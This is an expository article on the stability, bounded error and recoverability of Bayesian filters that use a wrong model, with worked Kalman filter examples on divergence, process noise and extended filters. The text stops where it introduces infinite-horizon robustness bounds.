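# Stability and robustness guarantees for systems that update beliefs with a wrong model

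## What do stability, bounded error and recoverability mean for a belief?

In statistics and control engineering, a belief is a probability distribution over something that a system cannot observe directly. The system revises it as data arrive. A ship's navigation computer maintains a belief about the ship's position, and an adaptive controller in a chemical plant maintains one about how strongly the plant will respond to a valve. Both need a model of how the hidden quantity changes and how it produces the data. The model is never quite right, because the sea has uncharted currents and the valve has worn since the engineers measured it.

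Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with feedback, has long had terms for the guarantees we would like such systems to have. Stability means that errors die out, bounded error means that they stay within a limit, and recoverability means that the system returns to normal within a stated time after a disturbance. These terms were developed for physical quantities such as engine speed. They need some care when applied to beliefs, because a belief can settle down and stop depending on where it started without being true or nearly true. It is usually easier to prove that a belief settles down than that it is close to the truth, which takes extra assumptions.

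### Beliefs about something fixed

Start with a hidden fact that does not change, such as the bias of a coin. The learner lists some hypotheses h, gives each a prior weight P(h), and after seeing evidence e applies Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis h, and P(e) is the average of those likelihoods, weighted by the prior. The new weights, called the posterior, serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Suppose the learner gives equal prior weight to just two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. One head raises the weight on 80% from 0.50 to 0.57, since 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.57. A tail then lowers it to 0.40.

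Now suppose the coin is fair. Neither hypothesis is true, but Bayes' rule can only shift weight between the two. If 100 tosses yield 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis are more than 600 million to one. The learner is almost certain of something false, yet the belief is stable. It has settled, and a learner who had started with only a thousandth of the weight on 60% would have reached almost the same belief.

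The example lacks realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses with positive prior weight. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses it as an assumption that breaks down for an agent smaller than the world it has to model. The coin example would satisfy it if the learner had initially given "fair" a weight of even 1%.

### Beliefs about something that moves

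Many hidden quantities change while the learner is tracking them. A filter is a procedure that follows such a quantity by alternating a prediction step and an update step. Write π(t) for the belief after t observations, T(x | x′) for the model's probability of moving from state x′ to state x, and g(y | x) for the likelihood of observation y in state x. Then:

- Prediction: ξ(x) = ∫ T(x | x′) · π(t−1)(x′) dx′
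- Update: π(t)(x) = g(y(t) | x) · ξ(x) / ∫ g(y(t) | x′) · ξ(x′) dx′

The update is Bayes' rule again, with the predicted belief ξ as its prior. *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) treats both the fixed and the moving case as a map from one belief and one observation to the next belief. This view is the most convenient for stability questions because control theory has long studied maps that are applied repeatedly.

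The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the case in which the model is linear and all its noise is Gaussian. The belief then stays Gaussian, so two numbers describe it completely: an estimate m and a reported variance P. Take the temperature x of a cold store, which a noisy thermometer measures every hour. The model is

x(t) = a · x(t−1) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t),

where w is random variation in the room with variance q and v is random error in the thermometer with variance r. Each hour the filter computes:

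- Predicted estimate: m⁻ = a · m(t−1)
- Predicted variance: P⁻ = a² · P(t−1) + q
- Gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r)
- New estimate: m(t) = m⁻ + K · (y(t) − m⁻)
- New reported variance: P(t) = (1 − K) · P⁻

The innovation is y(t) − m⁻, the difference between what the learner observed and what it had predicted. The gain is the fraction of the innovation that goes into the new estimate, which is nearly all of it when the prediction is uncertain and the thermometer accurate, and hardly any in the opposite case. With a = 1, q = 1 and r = 2, a reported variance of 1 rises to 2 in the prediction, the gain is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the update brings the variance back to 1. So the gain stays at 0.5, and the filter moves its estimate halfway towards every reading. If the estimate is −18 degrees and the thermometer shows −15, the innovation is 3 and the new estimate is −16.5.

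The data appear only in the equation for the estimate. The gain and reported variance depend only on a, q and r, so this filter will report a variance of 1 however badly its predictions fail. This is why a Kalman filter's reported variance can shrink while its error grows.

### How a model can be wrong

The cold store has room for every common kind of mistake.

- The prior may be wrong: the filter starts at +5 degrees when the room is at −18.
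- The dynamics may be wrong: the model has the temperature wandering at random, while in fact a failing compressor lets the room warm by a degree an hour.
- The observation model may be wrong: the thermometer reads 5 degrees high and the model has no term for an offset.
- The noise level may be wrong: the thermometer's true variance is 8 where the model has 2. The filter then follows each reading too closely, and the variance of its actual error is 3 while it reports 1.
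- The whole hypothesis class may be wrong: the store has a warm end and a cold end, and no single temperature x describes it.

Strictly, a model is misspecified when no member of its class generates the data. A filter with one fixed set of dynamics is a class with a single member, so any error in those dynamics makes it misspecified. A poor prior over a class that contains the truth is not misspecification in this sense, although some of the filtering literature uses the word for that case too. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong starting belief introduces a discrepancy once, while wrong dynamics can add a new one at every step. A wrong observation model can also add one at every update.

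A wrong hypothesis class is the hardest of these for a learner to notice from its own beliefs. In Bayesian linear regression, a learner fits an unknown curve as a weighted sum of fixed functions and keeps a belief about the weights. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, describes this method as overconfident if those functions are wrong. More data narrow the belief about the weights whether or not any weights can fit the curve well.

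### Two ways to measure the distance

Measuring how wrong a model is, or how far apart two beliefs are, requires a distance between probability distributions. Two such distances are enough for most purposes.

The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using distribution q when p is true:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

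For a fair coin, the loss per toss, in natural logarithms, is 0.223 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis, so the belief above settled on 60%. The measure is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1. A fair coin and an 80% coin are 0.3 apart, because they differ by that much on the event "heads". (Some authors double it, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

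A filter's prediction step never increases the total variation distance between two beliefs that use the same dynamics, but its update step can increase it greatly. Suppose one learner gives a rare fault a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%, so their beliefs are 0.009 apart. An alarm then sounds that is 100 times likelier with the fault than without it. The first learner's probability rises to 50% and the second's to 9%, so the distance is now 0.41. Wang and Gorodetsky proved that an update multiplies the distance by at most the observation's highest likelihood under any hypothesis, divided by its average likelihood under either one of the two priors. Here that factor is about 50, which gives a bound of 0.45, close to the actual distance. Beliefs move apart when the data are surprising, which happens more often with a wrong model than with a right one.

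### What a belief has to do to count as stable

The classical notion of stability comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician of the late nineteenth century. It applies to an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, an equilibrium is stable if a trajectory that starts near it stays near it, meaning that the distance never exceeds γ(initial distance) for some increasing function γ with γ(0) = 0. It is asymptotically stable if the distance also shrinks to zero over time. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like number that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step.

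A filter's belief has no equilibrium, since each new observation moves it, so stability is defined by comparing two beliefs that receive the same data. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) consider a system whose true prior is μ and an observer who starts the filter from a wrong prior ν. The filter is stable if the belief that started from ν merges with the belief that started from μ. They also require that anything with probability zero under ν have probability zero under μ. Without this condition, the observer could exclude the truth at the start, and Bayes' rule could not correct the error because it multiplies prior probabilities and so leaves a zero at zero.

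Suppose two filters in the cold store start 8 degrees apart, each with a reported variance of 1. Both move halfway towards the same reading, so the gap between them halves every hour, to 4, 2, 1 and so on, and after ten hours it is below a hundredth of a degree. The square of the gap serves as a Lyapunov function. The gap doesn't depend on the readings, so it halves whether or not the thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees high, the two filters will soon agree closely on a temperature that is 5 degrees too high. Stability in Lyapunov's sense guarantees that the starting point will not matter, even when the filters converge on the wrong temperature.

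Bounded-input bounded-output stability guarantees that the error stays bounded under continuing disturbances, as long as each disturbance stays below some limit. For a belief, the natural disturbance is the new mistake made at each step. Wang and Gorodetsky apply the idea to methods that compute each posterior only approximately. They show that the distance between the computed belief and the exact posterior, which they call the learning error, stays bounded as long as the approximation error made at each step does.

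Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound on the error in that distance is informative only if it is below 1. Their bound, as they note, grows with the number of steps, because the factor by which they multiply the old error is never below 1. For quantities with no built-in maximum, such as an estimation error in degrees, proving any bound is informative. For example, a filter with gain K multiplies its old error by a · (1 − K) at each step. If the room's temperature tends to run away from its set point, with a = 1.1, and the gain has fallen to 0.05, that factor is 1.045 and the error grows without limit.

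Input-to-state stability joins the two promises. Schoellig and colleagues state it as an inequality:

error at time t ≤ β(initial error, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The function β falls to zero as t grows, and γ increases from γ(0) = 0, so the initial error fades and the remaining error depends on the size of the disturbances. Asymptotic stability is the special case with no disturbances. *Differentially Private Average Consensus* (2015), summarising earlier work by Jiang and Wang, notes that the eventual error depends only on the long-run size of the disturbances, so any error caused by early disturbances also fades.

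This definition comes closest to what one wants from a learner with a wrong model, because one can treat the model's mistakes as the disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues do this by putting model error and outside shocks into a single term. Doing so assumes that the model's mistakes have a fixed maximum size, but a mistake in the dynamics often grows with the state. If the true a is 1.1 and the model has 1.0, the hourly prediction is off by a tenth of x, which is a small disturbance only while x is small.

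A guarantee can also cover only part of a belief. *Notions of Input to Output Stability* compares several definitions that apply to an output of the system and coincide with input-to-state stability when the output is the whole state. A guarantee about a Kalman filter's estimate m is partial in this sense, since it leaves open whether the reported variance P can be trusted.

### The recursion behind most bounds

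A large share of the bounded-error results about beliefs come from one short calculation. Let P be the belief that the correct model would produce from the data so far, Q the learner's belief from the same data, and e(t) the distance between them. Let Q* be the belief that results from updating the learner's previous belief for one step with the correct model. By the triangle inequality, e(t) is at most the distance from P to Q* plus the distance from Q* to Q. The first distance is the old error after one correct step, and the second is the new error from updating with the wrong model.

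Suppose the correct step is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed factor C below 1, and suppose the new error is never more than ε. Then

e(t+1) ≤ C · e(t) + ε

Applying this repeatedly gives

e(1) ≤ C · e(0) + ε

e(2) ≤ C² · e(0) + ε · (1 + C)

e(t) ≤ Cᵗ · e(0) + ε · (1 + C + C² + … + Cᵗ⁻¹)

The sum in the last bracket equals (1 − Cᵗ) / (1 − C). As t grows, Cᵗ goes to zero, the initial error vanishes, and the long-run error is at most

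ε / (1 − C)

This is input-to-state stability in its simplest form, with β equal to Cᵗ · e(0) and γ equal to ε / (1 − C).

The failing compressor shows that the bound can be exact. Each hour the room warms by a degree that the model does not expect, and the update then removes half of the gap between the room and the estimate. So C is 0.5, the new error is half a degree, and the formula gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If the estimate starts with no error, the average gap after each update is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1 degree.

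González and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the expected total variation distance, in filters whose prior and dynamics are wrong but whose observation model is right. Since total variation cannot exceed 1 anyway, they remark, the bound is informative only if ε is smaller than 1 − C. How quickly it stops being informative can be seen by holding ε at 0.02, a model that misses by two percentage points at most on any event per step, and letting C rise:

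| C | Long-run bound ε / (1 − C) | Steps until 1% of the initial error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 90 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 459 |

The model is equally good in every row. Only the rate at which the filter forgets changes, and by C = 0.98 the guarantee is empty. At C = 1 the permitted error grows by ε at every step, without limit. Near the bottom of the table the bound is also very sensitive to C. An engineer who estimates C as 0.95 when it is really 0.97 will promise an error of at most 0.40, when the correct bound is 0.67. The filter may still perform well when the bound is empty, but this argument cannot prove that it does.

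### Coming back after a shock

Stability and boundedness describe long-run behaviour without setting a deadline, whereas recoverability sets one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define recoverability using signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity behaves over time. Suppose a signal is required to stay between 2 and 4 and has just left that range. The system is recoverable if the signal returns to the range within a time α, and durable if it then stays there for at least a time β. This differs from a common formula for stability, which is satisfied by any return within the deadline. Their definition applies to the first return, so a signal that enters the range and immediately leaves again fails.

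For a belief, the requirement might be that the estimate is within 1 degree of the truth on average. Suppose a delivery of warm goods suddenly raises the temperature of the cold store by 8 degrees. Over the next three hourly readings, the average error falls to 4, 2 and then 1 degree, so the filter recovers in three hours. If the deadline is five hours, it recovers two hours before the deadline, and Chen and colleagues use this margin as their score for recoverability.

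The recursion supplies a deadline in general. Write B for the floor ε / (1 − C). The bound on e(t) rearranges to B + Cᵗ · (e(0) − B), so the error is certain to have come down to a level L once

t ≥ log( (e(0) − B) / (L − B) ) / log(1 / C)

With C = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the floor is 0.2. If a shock leaves a belief completely wrong, at distance 1, the belief is back within 0.3 after 20 steps and within 0.21 after 42. The formula does not guarantee a return to 0.2 or below by any particular step. A wrong model therefore limits what recovery can mean. With the compressor failing, waiting cannot bring the average error below 1 degree, so the system cannot meet a requirement of half a degree until somebody changes the model.

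Durability needs a finite β for a different reason. Even with a perfect model, the error in the cold store has a standard deviation of 1 degree and exceeds 2 degrees in either direction about one hour in 22. A guarantee that the error will stay within 2 degrees for a week would nearly always fail.

### Error compared with what?

So far, "error" has meant the gap between a belief and the true temperature in some places and the gap between two beliefs in others. A third measure is also in common use.

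- Distance from the truth: how far the belief lies from the actual hidden state.
- Distance from the correct model's belief: how far it lies from what a learner with the right model would believe on the same data. Filter stability and the bound of González and colleagues use this one.
- Mismatch with incoming data: how far the observations depart from the learner's predictions, as seen in the innovations or in the log-likelihood.

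While running, the learner can measure only the mismatch with incoming data. Measuring the other two requires knowing the hidden state or the correct model, which a designer may know in a simulation but not once the system is in use.

All three yardsticks show a problem when the compressor is failing. The estimate lags the room temperature by 1 degree on average. It also lags the estimate of a filter whose model includes the failure by 1 degree, which puts the two beliefs 0.38 apart in total variation. The innovations average 2 degrees where the model implies an average of zero, so a test on incoming data could detect the problem. The yardsticks agree in this example, but small changes to it break each of the links between them.

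Now suppose the compressor has been repaired but the thermometer reads 5 degrees high. Once the filter has settled, its estimate and its prediction of the next reading are also 5 degrees too high, so the predictions match the readings on average. The innovations average zero and have exactly the variance the model implies, so no test on them will ever reveal the error. The belief is far from both the truth and the correct model's belief, even though the data fit the model perfectly.

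A filter can also make bad predictions while holding a correct belief. If we add a humidity gauge whose readings have nothing to do with temperature, and give the filter a very bad model of it, the filter's humidity predictions will keep failing. But the humidity likelihood is the same for every temperature, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, and the belief about temperature is exactly the correct one.

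A belief can be close to the truth but far from the correct model's belief. Suppose a fair coin is hidden under a cup. The correct belief is 50% heads, which is 0.5 away from the truth in total variation whichever way the coin landed. A learner who says 99% heads is 0.49 from the correct belief, but only 0.01 from the truth if the coin happens to be heads. Over many such coins, his average distance from the truth is also 0.5, so this measure can't distinguish him from a learner with the correct belief, although the log-likelihood can.

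By the triangle inequality, a belief's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the correct belief plus the correct belief's distance from the truth. A guarantee of the González type therefore limits the distance from the truth when the data are informative enough to bring the correct belief close to it, which has to be shown separately. Linking the data to the belief requires a different assumption, that two different hidden states, or two different models, cannot keep producing the same observations. The offset thermometer violates this assumption.

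Demski and Garrabrant observe that Bayes' rule guarantees something about prediction even without realizability, when every hypothesis is false. Over any length of time, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any given hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. But the learner's posterior may still oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables may be poor.

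## Why can a Kalman filter grow more confident while its error grows?

Spacecraft navigation was one of the first major uses of the Kalman filter, and engineers soon met a failure they called divergence. The filter estimated a spacecraft's orbit by combining the equations of motion with ground stations' measurements of its distance or speed. As measurements accumulated, the reported variance shrank, as it should, but sometimes the estimate moved steadily away from the real orbit. Sherman (1965), in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, reported on a year of work for NASA on how the filter's behaviour depended on the equations of motion, the initial variances, the kinds of observation and the measurement noise. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, still considered divergence perhaps the worst drawback of the method.

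Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968), in *Suboptimal Filtering*, attribute most of the problem to errors in the equations of motion. If these equations leave out a small force, such as drag or a gas leak, the computed path can move further and further from the real one, even when both start at the same point. The paper considers errors in the measurement model generally less serious because they stay bounded, as the cold-store thermometer's offset did.

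They also wondered why nobody had given the problem much attention before. Analysts had been fitting orbits by least squares for much longer, and a wrong model should damage those fits too. They guessed that analysts processed the data in batches and threw out old batches when the fit got worse. A Kalman filter on board a spacecraft couldn't do this because it usually lacked the memory to keep old measurements.

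Several people then worked out how much a model error degrades the filter's estimates. Hagar's survey of this work includes Schlee, Standish and Toda (1967), on divergence, and Price (1968), *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*. Most of these studies derived equations for the variance of the filter's actual error, which can be very different from the variance the filter computes.

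### A variance that ignores the data

The reported variance depends only on the model, as in the cold store, so an engineer could compute the whole sequence of variances before a launch. These variances describe how large the error would be if the model were right.

*Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (Nishimura, 1970) distinguishes three variances. The computed variance is the one the filter outputs, the actual variance is the mean squared error of its estimates, and the optimal variance is what a filter with the correct model would achieve. Calculating the actual variance requires a second model that is treated as the true one. For example, *Square-Root Algorithms for Model Sensitivity Analysis* (Morf, Verriest and colleagues, 1977) gives a method for calculating the difference between the actual and computed variances, but the user has to supply the "actual" parameters.

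Nishimura proved that if the dynamics and the observation equation are right, and the engineer does not underestimate the initial variance, the process noise or the measurement noise, the reported variance is never smaller than the actual variance. If the engineer underestimates all three, the reported variance is never larger than the actual variance. So as long as the equations are correct, an engineer can keep the filter from being overconfident by choosing high values for all three.

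Even then, caution can make the estimates less accurate. In one of his examples, a spacecraft travels at constant speed while a station measures its distance. When the filter started with ten times the correct variance for the speed, its actual error was at first considerably larger than the optimal error. The filter also performed badly when it started with half the correct variance.

### A drifting quantity

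Wrong dynamics affect the filter differently, as a simple example shows. Suppose x rises by d at every step, so x(t) = d · t, and each reading equals x plus noise of variance r. The filter models x as constant, with a = 1 and q = 0. If the filter starts with no information about x, its first estimate is the first reading, with reported variance r.

The model adds no process noise, so at the second step the predicted variance is still r. The gain is r / (r + r) = 1/2 and the new reported variance is r/2. At the third step the gain is 1/3 and the variance r/3. In general,

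- Gain: K(t) = 1/t
- Reported variance: P(t) = r/t
- Estimate: m(t) = the mean of all t readings

The true values so far are d, 2d, 3d and so on up to td, and their mean is d(t + 1)/2. The current value is td. On average, then, the estimate is too low by

td − d(t + 1)/2 = d(t − 1)/2

With d = 0.1 and r = 1, this gives:

| Readings | Average error | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
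| 10 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | 0.03 |

From the ninth reading onwards, the error due to drift is larger than the reported standard deviation. The arithmetic behind the reported variance is still correct, because measurement noise contributes a variance of r/t to the mean of t readings. The reported variance excludes the error due to drift because the model does not include drift.

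The readings show the error, but the filter now gives them almost no weight. At the hundredth step, the reading is on average 5 above the old estimate and the gain is 0.01, so the estimate rises by 0.05 while x rises by 0.1. The estimate continues to rise at half the speed of x.

The effect of this filter's starting point fades, but more and more slowly. If two copies differ after ten readings, they differ by only a tenth as much after a hundred. In the recursion behind the last section's bounds, the contraction factor is now 1 − 1/t, which approaches 1 as t grows, and at 1 the bounds no longer limit the error.

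### Keeping the gain up

The usual remedy is to give the model some process noise, whether or not anything random disturbs x. The predicted variance then rises by q at each step and the gain can no longer fall to zero. It settles at the value K for which

q = K² · r / (1 − K)

and the reported variance settles at K · r. Hagar derives an equivalent formula.

Once the gain has settled, the drift acts on the average error as the failing compressor did, except that each update removes a fraction K of the gap instead of half:

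new error = (1 − K) · (old error + d)

The error settles at (1 − K) · d / K, so a small amount of process noise bounds an error that would otherwise grow forever. With d = 0.1 and r = 1 again, a gain of 0.05 leaves an average error of 1.9, while the reported standard deviation is 0.22. A gain of 0.2 reduces the average error to 0.4, with a reported standard deviation of 0.45.

These cases illustrate the "true" and "apparent" divergence that *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates on a simple system with one variable. In the usual sense of the terms, divergence is true if the error grows without limit, as it does for the running mean, and apparent if the error levels off far above the reported error. With a gain of 0.05, the error is bounded but more than eight times the reported standard deviation, which may make the estimate as useless to a navigator as one whose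 error grows without limit.

A higher gain has a price, since the estimate follows the noise in the readings more closely. For a settled gain K, measurement noise contributes a variance of K · r / (2 − K) to the actual error. Adding this to the square of the drift error gives the total:

| Gain K | Error from drift | Error from noise (standard deviation) | Total (root mean square) | Reported standard deviation |
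|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The total error is smallest near K = 0.28, but finding that value requires knowing d, and an engineer who knew d would put the drift into the model. A gain that is somewhat too high adds much less error here than one that is too low. A gain of 0.5 produces about a fifth more error than the best gain, while a gain of 0.05 produces four times the error of the best gain. A high gain makes the filter more vulnerable to a single bad reading, which is one reason for the outlier-resistant update rules covered in later sections.

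In practice, engineers often guess the process noise. *Covariance Realism* describes trial and error as the traditional way to choose it for orbit determination, and warns that this can fail. Its alternative is to calculate q from the uncertainty in the force model's parameters. Jazwinski (1969), in *Adaptive filtering*, adapted the filter as it runs, which depends on tests of the innovations.

Process noise also hides information. Jazwinski and colleagues distinguish between steering a spacecraft during a flight and analysing the flight afterwards. Steering requires a usable position. In the later analysis, the unexplained residuals are the interesting part because they can reveal a force that nobody had modelled, and compensating for model error can destroy that evidence.

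### When the error stays bounded

In the drift example, the model made the same mistake at every step. Price's analysis is more general. He allows for errors in the dynamics and the noise variances at the same time, and derives a linear recursion for the variance of the actual error. That variance stays bounded if the recursion is asymptotically stable without its forcing terms, which feed in new error from outside, and if the forcing terms are themselves bounded.

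With one variable, it is easy to see what the conditions require. Let the true dynamics have coefficient a and the model b. Subtracting the filter's estimate from the true state gives

error(t) = (1 − K) · b · error(t−1) + (1 − K) · (a − b) · x(t−1) + noise

The first condition is that (1 − K) · b must lie between −1 and 1, so that old errors fade. An engineer can check this on paper, since K and b are both part of the filter. The second condition is that everything else on the right-hand side must stay bounded. That includes (a − b) · x, which depends on the true system, so the engineer has to know something about that system to check it.

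Several theorems from this period concern only the first condition. Deyst and Price (1968), in *Conditions for Asymptotic Stability of the Discrete, Minimum Variance, Linear, Estimator*, examine when the filter itself is stable. Hagar summarises a result of this kind by Jazwinski. It requires the readings over some fixed number of steps to carry information about every part of the state (uniform complete observability), and the assumed process noise to reach every part of it (uniform complete controllability). The drifting example with q = 0 fails the second requirement. In a filter that meets both, the effect of the starting point decays exponentially. But checking these requirements on the model alone does not show that the estimate is near the truth.

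### Why more process noise does not always help

If the true system is stable, x stays bounded on average, and so does the mistake (a − b) · x. Patel and Toda (1977), in *Modeling Error Analysis of Stationary Linear Discrete-Time Filters*, calculate bounds for such systems. In their example, the main variable shrinks to about a third of its size and changes sign at each step, and the model's coefficient may be wrong by up to 0.1. The filter's mean squared error is then at most 3.450, while a filter with the exact coefficient could not get below 3.390. So a substantial error in the dynamics raises the mean squared error by less than 2%. Their general formula gives a looser bound of 4.246, and they warn that such bounds may be too pessimistic for systems close to instability.

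An unstable system is much less forgiving. Suppose x grows by 1% per step and the model has it constant, so a = 1.01 and b = 1. With a gain of 0.2 the factor on old errors is 0.8, which easily satisfies the first condition. But the new mistake at each step is proportional to x. In the long run the average error settles at a fixed share of x,

(1 − K) · 0.01 / (K + 0.01)

which is 3.8% for K = 0.2. When x is 10 the error is 0.38, below the reported standard deviation of 0.45. Some 230 steps later x is 100 and the error is 3.8, and the filter still reports 0.45. Raising the gain to 0.5 reduces the share to about 1%, but 1% of a quantity that grows without limit is also unlimited. The same is true of a much smaller error in the coefficient, which only takes longer to matter.

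Hagar gives a more realistic example, in which two spacecraft are a few kilometres apart and about to meet in orbit. Doppler radar measures their closing speed, which the filter models as constant. Under Hagar's simplifying assumptions, this is correct only if the second craft approaches exactly along the local horizontal. At any other small angle, gravity makes the true closing speed grow exponentially. Without process noise, the filter's gain vanishes and its estimate diverges. Adding process noise keeps the gain from vanishing and improves the estimate for a while, but the estimate still diverges eventually. Hagar concludes that process noise is effective against small, bounded model errors but only delays divergence when the errors are unbounded.

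This agrees with Fitzgerald's general finding that a higher assumed level of process noise may or may not correct the divergence. In these examples, raising the gain to 1 and ignoring the model does work, because the sensor measures x directly. The error is then just the noise in the latest reading. But a navigator who measures only distance and wants to know velocity still needs a model, because he has to use the equations of motion to get one from the other.

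Divergence can also come from rounding errors in the computer rather than from the model. Fitzgerald also treats this kind, which mattered a great deal on the machines of the time. In a study of a spacecraft approaching a planet, Thornton and Bierman (1976) found that rounding errors in the conventional algorithm could be large enough to hide important modelling errors. Similar problems occur in radar tracking. *Decoupled Kalman filters for phased array radar tracking* (Daum and Fitzgerald, 1983) explains two common types of divergence in an analysis of ill-conditioning, the tendency of some calculations to magnify small errors. Better algorithms can fix the numerical problem, but they don't correct a wrong model.

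### Nonlinear systems

Orbits are not linear, so most of these engineers were using an approximation. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curved function in the model with its tangent line at the current estimate, then applies the usual equations. It recomputes these lines after every observation. Since the slopes depend on the estimate, the gain and the reported variance now depend on the data. The variance is still not a check on the error, because a bad estimate gives bad slopes, which are then used to compute the variance.

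Suppose a meter measures the square of a steady flow speed x, plus noise of variance 0.01. The true speed is 1, and for simplicity every reading is exactly 1. The filter's model is exactly right. Its estimate starts at 0.1 with a variance of 1, so the initial error of 0.9 is within its reported standard deviation of 1. The slope of x² at 0.1 is only 0.2, so the filter calculates that a large change in speed is needed to explain the first reading. The estimate jumps to 4.06, while the reported standard deviation falls to 0.45. At 4.06 the slope is over 8, so the filter treats the second reading as extremely informative. The estimate moves to 2.15, with a reported standard deviation of 0.012. After the third reading the estimate is 1.97, still wrong by about ninety reported standard deviations, and the gain is now so low that further readings correct it only slowly.

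If the filter had started at 0.9 with the same variance, a single reading would have brought it to 1.005. The guarantees for the extended filter are local for this reason. Proofs that its error stays bounded generally assume that the initial error and the noise are small enough for the neglected curvature to stay unimportant. For the linear filter, whether the error fades does not depend on its initial size.

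A large shock can push an extended Kalman filter outside the region where its guarantee holds, and nothing ensures that it will return. Jazwinski and colleagues describe a precaution for orbit work. The program checks that the estimate has moved from its reference path by no more than a small fraction of the distances to the central body and the tracking station. If it has moved further, the program reprocesses the measurements before accepting new ones.

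Another remedy is to assume that the sensor is noisier than it is. Engineers did this when they prepared for Space Shuttle flights, where very precise measurements could arrive while the position error was still large. In the flow example, raising the assumed variance from 0.01 to 1 changes the first three estimates to 0.29, 0.68 and 0.91, with a reported standard deviation of 0.56 at the end. This remedy lowers the gain, whereas the drifting quantity needed a higher one, so an engineer who knows only that a filter has diverged can't tell whether to raise or lower the gain.

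A third approach computes the gain in advance from one linear approximation and uses the curved functions only for predictions. This can guarantee bounded error even when the initial estimate is far from the truth. For continuous-time filters of this type with a correct linear model of the dynamics, the error stays bounded as long as the sensor's true slope is everywhere more than half the slope used to compute the gain. The flow meter does not meet this condition at low speeds, because its slope at 0.1 is a tenth of its slope at 1.

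## When does a wrong model of the dynamics cause only a bounded error in belief?

In the Kalman filter examples, a wrong model sometimes caused a fixed error and sometimes a growing one, depending on whether the filter removed old errors faster than the model added new ones. For a Kalman filter, we can check this with a formula for the error. Filters with beliefs of arbitrary shape rarely have such a formula, so the results about them start from filter stability, the property that two filters with different starting beliefs come to agree if they receive the same data.

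### How a filter forgets its starting belief

Suppose a machine is either healthy or faulty. Each hour, a healthy machine stays healthy with probability 0.9, and a technician repairs a faulty one with probability 0.2. If two observers assign probabilities p and p′ to "healthy", their predictions for the next hour are 0.2 + 0.7p and 0.2 + 0.7p′. Their disagreement shrinks to 0.7 of its size before either has seen any data. Dynamics that shrink disagreement this way are called mixing, because the state changes so much that its current value soon depends little on its old one.

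González and colleagues calculate how strongly various continuous systems mix. Suppose the next state is h(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and h(x) never lies further than M from zero. With one variable, their formula implies that a prediction multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by at most

1 − κ, where κ = 2 · (1 − Φ(M/σ))

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Imagine a room whose thermostat brings the expected temperature to within 1 degree of the set point, however warm the room was an hour ago. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the factor is 0.68. At half a degree it is 0.95, and at a quarter of a degree 0.9999. So randomness in the system helps a filter to forget, and a nearly deterministic system may hardly help at all.

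Informative data can also make a filter forget its initial belief. The cold store's temperature followed a random walk, which has no pull towards a set point. If two beliefs are far enough apart, a prediction leaves them almost completely separate, so the guaranteed contraction factor for predictions is 1, meaning no contraction. The gap between the two filters halved every hour only because both moved towards the same reading. González and colleagues prove that updates alone can make two filters merge, as long as the updates keep contracting the gap enough.

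But data can also prevent forgetting. Suppose a dial has four positions in a circle, and each minute it either stays put or moves on by one, with equal probability. A sensor shows without error whether the position is odd or even. One observer starts out thinking positions 1 and 3 equally likely, while another gives position 1 a probability of 90%. Without the sensor, they would soon agree, because both would consider all four positions about equally likely. With it, they can count every move but never learn where the dial started, so their disagreement lasts forever. Theorems about filter stability need conditions that exclude such cases, for example that the state can jump directly from any position to any other.

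### From a limited time to an unlimited one

Over a fixed period, a sufficiently small error in the model causes only a small error in the belief. Mathematicians proved this long ago, but their bounds grow rapidly with the length of the period, which makes the bounds of little use for a filter that runs for years. *Model Robustness of Finite State Nonlinear Filtering over the Infinite Time Horizon* (Chigansky and van Handel, 2007) shows how forgetting gives a bound that holds for all time.

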